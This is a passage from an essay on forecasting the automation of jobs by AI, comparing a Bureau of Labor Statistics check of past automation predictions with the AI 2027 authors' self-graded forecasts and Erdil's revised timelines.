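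The Bureau of Labor Statistics article gives a better test. It takes occupations that well-known works on automation had named as especially vulnerable and compares their growth from 1999 to 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018 and with the bureau's projections. If robots and AI had begun to destroy these jobs, growth should have been much weaker in the second decade. The article finds little support for a general acceleration of job loss. It attributes part of the error to forecasters considering which tasks a machine could do but neglecting growing demand, new tasks within the same job and the variety of work under one title.

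This evidence is limited for technology workers because the comparison ends in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and AI at that time could not write a working program from a description. Frey and Osborne were also forecasting capabilities that computers mostly lacked. Agents in 2026 can already finish many programming tasks, so forecasters today need to guess less about the technology and more about what employers will do with it.

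The AI forecasters have a short record, but they have checked it themselves. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own research during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%.

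In November they found that they had underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. By METR's estimate, this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, although progress on the earlier measures had been behind it. Both results can be right, because a company can fall behind on test scores or revenue while its researchers come to depend on AI sooner than expected. A forecast can therefore change a lot with the choice of measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were already relying less on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, because nobody could say what length would correspond to replacing an engineer.

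Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked him why it should take another 30 years to automate everything that people can do remotely, which would have meant the mid-2050s. In November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040, about 15 years earlier, though the two dates may not refer to exactly the same milestone. Over roughly the same period, the official projection for developers fell and one AI forecaster's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
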